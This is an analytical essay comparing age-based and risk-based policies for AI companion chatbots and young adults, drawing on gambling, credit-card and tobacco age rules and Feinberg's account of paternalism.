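A model that uses clues about someone's life may already answer a 19-year-old and a 35-year-old differently, even if nobody decided that it should. The four main proposals are to draw a single line at 18 and leave adults free, to add a tier for people aged about 18 to 24, to give everyone the same baseline protection, and to have the model respond to signs of risk whatever the user's age. Real products mix these approaches, but the drawbacks of each are easier to see separately.

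### A single line at 18

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known defender of a sharp line between teenagers and adults. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) put safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers but reversed the emphasis for everyone else, using the slogan "Treat our adult users like adults". In his view, a model should flirt with adults who ask for it and help them write a story that depicts a suicide, but should do neither for teenagers. When a plan to allow erotica for verified adults was criticised that October, Altman replied that OpenAI was not trying to be "the world's moral police", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*.

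An 18-year-old can vote, marry and sign a lease, and it is hard to see why a software company should know better than she does whom she should talk to at night. A single threshold at 18 also requires the company to learn only whether she has reached that age. Every further distinction between users gives the company a reason to find out more about people who have confided in it, and Altman compares what people tell a chatbot with what they tell a doctor or a lawyer.

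Mistakes about age weaken this argument because young adults bear much of the harm. Altman called asking adults for identification a worthwhile compromise of their privacy. He also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. If the system mistook a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old, OpenAI could report her crisis to the family she had just left.

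### An extra tier for ages 18 to 24

No prominent organisation appears to have proposed a full set of chatbot rules for young adults, so the arguments for one come mainly from other fields. In 2016 the legal scholars Elizabeth Scott and Richard Bonnie and the psychologist Laurence Steinberg argued that criminal justice should treat young adulthood as a transitional category. They doubted that juvenile courts should take everyone up to 21, because people aged 18 to 20 differ from younger teenagers. But they thought punishment and rehabilitation should take account of young adults' greater impulsiveness.

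The British government has made a similar case about gambling. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum* (2024) notes that many young adults are managing money for the first time or have moved away from people who could support them. The point about support applies even more directly to companion chatbots than to betting sites.

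A tier for young adults could change the default settings without removing any features. A 19-year-old might start with shorter sessions and more questions about her life offline, which she could turn off if they irritated her. That would interfere much less with her autonomy than a ban on romance. A compulsory tier is harder to defend, because it would require age checks for older adults too and restrict every young adult for the sake of a minority.

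### The same protection for everyone

Natali Helberger and three colleagues, who study consumer law and digital markets, argued in 2022 that nearly all consumers are potentially vulnerable online, because companies can observe them closely and adjust what they see. On this view, it is a mistake to single out a few fragile groups and assume everyone else can look after themselves. Elgan took a similar view in complaining that OpenAI reserved its safer ChatGPT for teenagers.

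A common baseline, with the same rules for users of every age, needs no age check and avoids a drop in protection at 18. It works well for behaviour that nobody could reasonably want, such as a false promise that a human is about to join the conversation. It works much less well for romance, because a rule strict enough to stop a chatbot from courting a 16-year-old would also deprive a 35-year-old widower of a companion he enjoys. Most people who favour a baseline would therefore probably keep some additional rules for minors.

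A baseline can also do harm if regulators set it too high. If it makes a companion more distant, users with no friends can lose far more than users with many, because talking to the companion may be their only conversation of the day.

### Responses that follow signs of risk

The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in "layers" and is not a label to attach to whole groups. She was writing about medical research, where ethics committees had tended to treat all women or all poor people as vulnerable. In her view, a person might be vulnerable in one situation and not in another, and could have several sources of vulnerability at once. Applied to chatbots, her argument suggests that a model should pay much more attention to a user's insomnia, recent breakup and shrinking circle of friends than to the age listed on the account.

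A hypothetical example shows what could be gained by detecting signs of harm instead of restricting users by age. Suppose 1,000 people aged 18 to 24 and 1,000 aged 35 to 44 use a romantic companion, and it seriously harms 60 of the younger group and 30 of the older. A tier of restrictions for young adults would cover the 60, but it would also restrict 940 others who were not being seriously harmed and miss all 30 of the older people. A system that recognised 70% of those being harmed and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would reach 63 people and wrongly flag 191. If it recognised only 40%, it would reach 36 people, fewer than the 60 covered by the tier.

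The case for watching for risk therefore depends on how well a model recognises it. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT often missed signs of a crisis, and a slow withdrawal from friends is probably harder to spot. Someone who wants to be left alone can also say everything is fine.

Privacy is the other difficulty. A remark about not seeing friends means more if the model has a record of the user mentioning five of them in the spring, but this requires the company to keep and analyse months of private conversation. The company could limit the intrusion by letting the model act on what it detects within the chat, with no human reader and no other use of the information. Even then, some people would stop confiding in a chatbot they thought was assessing them.

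### Soft and hard paternalism

Whether these approaches respect a young adult's autonomy depends on the kind of choice they interfere with. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from harmful choices that are not truly voluntary, and allows brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice for the person's own good. Of the two, Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism as a basis for criminal law.

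The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Mill thought that once the man knows the bridge is unsafe, others should normally let him decide. Pulling him back again at that point would be hard paternalism.

Feinberg listed conditions that make a choice less than fully voluntary. The person may lack competence, be under pressure, be subtly manipulated or have a false belief about what they are choosing. They may also be tired, agitated or overcome by strong emotion. Hardly any decision is free of all these conditions, so Feinberg asked only whether it was voluntary enough, and he raised the standard as the possible harm became more serious or harder to reverse.

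Emotional reliance on a chatbot is only partly voluntary. A user may stay because she falsely believes that the chatbot will suffer when she leaves, or because it manipulates her by answering each goodbye with a reproach. A rule to prevent both is soft paternalism at most, and may not be paternalism at all, since it restricts what the company does to her and leaves her free to stay for better reasons.

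A choice can be voluntary even when a persuasive system has influenced it. Few people would say that someone is less free because a good argument changed her mind. A 19-year-old seems to be choosing voluntarily if she knows that her companion is software, has compared it with the people around her and still prefers it when she is calm. Taking the companion away from her would be hard paternalism, even if she would be happier without it.

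Her stated preference may not be decisive, though. If she has gradually lost her friends, she may say she prefers the chatbot because she has nothing left to compare it with. Kirk and colleagues' trial found tentative evidence that attachment can outlast enjoyment, which is some reason to check. Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow the model to ask whether she misses her friends or to suggest a few days' break, but it would not allow the company to keep her away from the chatbot if she came back and said she had thought about it.

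Age matters to this test mainly because it affects competence. A 16-year-old's immaturity alone gives some reason to doubt that a decision made while upset is voluntary enough. The mixed evidence on people aged 18 to 21 does not justify the same presumption for a 19-year-old. Fatigue, distress and deception also make a 35-year-old's decisions less voluntary.

### Britain's lower stakes for online slots

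Britain limits stakes on online slots (digital fruit machines) to £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24. According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the £5 limit began on April 9, 2025, and the £2 limit on May 21.

DCMS's case for the lower limit was that similar bets could do young adults more harm. It relied partly on survey data, in which 1% of people aged 16 to 24 were problem gamblers, compared with 0.3% of everyone surveyed. The department also cited young adults' lower incomes, their continuing brain development and a study linking problem gambling with suicide attempts in this age group. However, young adults were less likely than older players to stake over £2 on more than half of their spins (2.1% compared with 3.9%).

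The choices in the public consultation were nearly the same as those in the debate about chatbots. Of respondents, 30% chose a £2 limit for young adults and 29% chose one limit for all adults, with operators treating youth as a warning sign. Another 30% rejected all the options, mostly because they wanted a limit of £2 or less. Some opponents said a separate limit for young adults was age discrimination and feared that it would set a precedent for other groups. The government replied that equality law permits different treatment by age if it is objectively justified.

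The figures so far give little evidence of whether the rule works. The government had predicted the limits would reduce operators' slot earnings by about 5%. Between January and March 2026, operators kept £773 million of what people staked on slots, 12% more than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). Active accounts rose by 6%, which explains about half of the increase. Earnings per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but some operators had changed how they counted sessions. None of these figures is broken down by age. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, promised a fuller assessment by the end of the year.

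The British limit is the closest precedent for a young-adult tier, since it covers an absorbing online product that people often use alone. But gambling sites already have to verify their customers' identities, and most chatbot companies do not. A regulator can also cap a stake without changing the game, whereas a rule about affection changes what the chatbot says. A limit on session length would be more like a stake cap. The cap is also hard paternalism towards a 23-year-old who understands the odds, because she cannot escape it by proving that she can afford to lose more.

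DCMS expected gambling operators that could not tell which customers were under 25 to limit everyone to £2 stakes. A similar rule would suit chatbots, because companies could avoid collecting identity documents by applying the stricter setting to all users.

Britain also plans to consider both age and risk in its gambling checks. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reported in July that the regulator would phase in checks on people who spend heavily online. Once these are fully in place, a net deposit of more than £1,000 in 24 hours will trigger a check for customers aged 25 and over, with a lower threshold of £750 for younger customers, according to CMS's *Gambling Law Reform Tracker*. A chatbot company could similarly check in with a 19-year-old after three hours of conversation and a 35-year-old after four. Both would get the same question,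 so a mistake about age would change its timing by only an hour.

### Credit cards before 21

In the United States, the CARD Act of 2009 bars companies from issuing a credit card to anyone under 21 who has neither a cosigner nor the independent means to repay. It also restricts how companies market cards to young people. *How Risky Are Young Borrowers?* (Debbaut, Ghent and colleagues, 2013) explains that Congress worried young adults would run up debts because they were impulsive or knew too little about money.

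Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *The CARD Act and Young Borrowers*, estimated that the law made people under 21 less likely to have a credit card, by 8 percentage points, or 15%. It is less clear that they needed protecting. In the 2013 analysis, borrowers aged 35 to 44 were 10 percentage points more likely than those aged 18 to 20 to fall seriously behind on a card, while the younger group was slightly more likely to fall only a month or two behind. The youngest borrowers had had less time to build up debt, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that a 19-year-old is the riskier customer.

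Cooper, Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado (2020), in *Consumption, Credit, and the Missing Young*, found that 27-year-olds in 2018 had opened their first credit account about six months later than 27-year-olds in 2006. The law is probably not the only cause, because the 2008 recession also changed how much people wanted to borrow. The law also seems to have harmed young people from poorer families more, since they had more trouble getting a cosigner than those with affluent parents.

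The CARD Act restricts only those applicants under 21 who cannot show that they are able to repay, which makes it softer than a flat ban. No comparable document could show that someone is able to cope with a romantic chatbot. If a 19-year-old instead needed someone to vouch for her before she could use a companion chatbot, students with supportive families would get access and isolated ones would not.

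Debbaut and colleagues also object more generally that an outsider can rarely tell whether another person's decision is a mistake. A student who has stopped seeing her friends may be withdrawing from life, or she may have left a group that treated her badly. The Act's marketing rules avoid this problem because they restrict the seller. A rule against using free trials to recruit first-year students to romantic companions would also avoid it, since no one would have to judge what a particular student says.

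### Tobacco at 21

The United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in December 2019. Shops must now check photo identification for anyone under 30, according to the FDA, which regulates tobacco.

Addiction was a large part of the argument for raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) reported that 54% of daily smokers were smoking daily before 18 and 85% by 21. The committee predicted that the higher age would eventually reduce smoking by about 12%. It expected the greatest effect on first use among 15- to 17-year-olds, because teenagers get most of their cigarettes from slightly older friends, and a 16-year-old knows fewer 21-year-olds than 18-year-olds.

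Later studies found the clearest effect among the people the law covered directly. Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, reviewed 23 studies and found moderate-quality evidence of less smoking at 18 to 20, but only low-quality evidence at 11 to 17. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, pooled four of the better-designed studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found that smoking was about one percentage point lower where the legal sales age was 21. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the effect could be zero.

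Some of the apparent decline in smoking under Tobacco 21 laws may be a change in what people admit. Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson, in *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping*, compared survey answers with biological traces of nicotine and tobacco. Under the new laws, people whose samples suggested that they smoked became less likely to say so, and some smokers bought cigarettes in another state. An age rule for companion chatbots could have a similar effect. A 19-year-old who expects to lose her chatbot if she mentions how much she uses it has good reason to hide it, and the model would not receive that warning sign.

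In other respects, tobacco is the weakest of the three precedents. No amount of smoking is good for anyone, whereas a conversation can comfort one person and isolate another. Tobacco age limits can also cut off supply from older friends, which has no real equivalent in conversational AI except when a 16-year-old borrows an adult's account. A ban on selling cigarettes does not restrict what anyone may read or hear.

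### A message at 3 a.m.

Suppose a user has spent four months talking to Mara, a romantic companion persona. At 3 a.m. they write that they have stopped seeing their friends. They have not mentioned suicide, and by now the company knows their age. The table shows what the model would do if the company followed each approach in its pure form.

| Approach | At 16 | At 19 | At 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
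| Line at 18 | Drops the romance, asks what happened and suggests a trusted adult | Replies as Mara, in the manner the user chose | Same as at 19 |
| Extra tier for 18 to 24 | Same as under a line at 18 | Steps out of character to ask about the friends and suggest a break, unless the user has turned this off | Replies as Mara, in the manner the user chose |
| Same baseline for everyone | Stays warm, does not welcome the withdrawal, asks about the friends | Same as at 16 | Same as at 16 |
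| Signs of risk | Asks what has changed and how the user is sleeping, then acts on the answer | Same as at 16 | Same as at 16 |

A 16-year-old would normally have reached a romantic Mara only because the service had misjudged their age. The romance should end, but if the model turned cold in the same reply, it would abandon someone who had just said that they had nobody else. It could first answer what the user wrote, as a friendly assistant rather than a girlfriend, and explain the change before the conversation ended. It could also ask whether there is a parent, teacher or older cousin they would find easy to talk to. Losing touch with friends is not an emergency, so alerting a parent without asking would probably do more harm than good by damaging the user's trust.

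The approaches differ most at 19. If the only age line is at 18, Mara could say she is glad to have the user to herself, if they asked for that kind of character. Altman would extend freedom only as far as it causes no harm, but one remark about friends might not reach that limit. This is the weakest point of a sharp line, because Mara's reply would reward the user's withdrawal just when they had mentioned it.

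An extra age tier would stop Mara, the AI girlfriend, from being possessive with the 19-year-old but not with the 35-year-old. That difference is hard to justify, because the older user is just as tired at 3 a.m. and the same sentence from Mara could discourage them just as much from ringing a friend. A common baseline would protect both users. Mara could say that she enjoys their conversations and ask which friend the user misses most. An adult who wants a romantic companion would lose only the companion's approval of their isolation, and someone who wanted a jealous character for a story could still ask for one as fiction.

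After a baseline reply, the model's next step should depend on the user's answer. If the user says that they work night shifts and their friends have all moved to another city, Mara could talk about something else or help to plan a visit. If the user says instead that they have barely slept for a week and have worked out that their friends are spying on them, the model should drop the persona, avoid agreeing with the suspicion and encourage them to see a doctor soon. Users of any age who write this need the same help. In an ambiguous case, age can reasonably affect the decision, because the risk of a first psychotic episode is highest in early adulthood.

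The model could still ask about friends too often. A 35-year-old who is asked about them every night may move to an app that never mentions them, and an isolated user may feel that even Mara disapproves. Asking once and sincerely accepting the answer fits soft paternalism, but asking again after the user has given a considered reply begins to look like hard paternalism.

A company whose only age threshold is 18 would refuse a romantic Mara to a user a week short of their eighteenth birthday, then offer the same user one without conditions a week later. A tier up to 25 would make that change smaller but add another at 25, just as a British gambler's limit rises from £2 to £5 on a birthday. A company could avoid most of the problem by leaving the teenage settings in place at 18 and letting the new adult turn off each one separately, without asking a parent or giving a reason.
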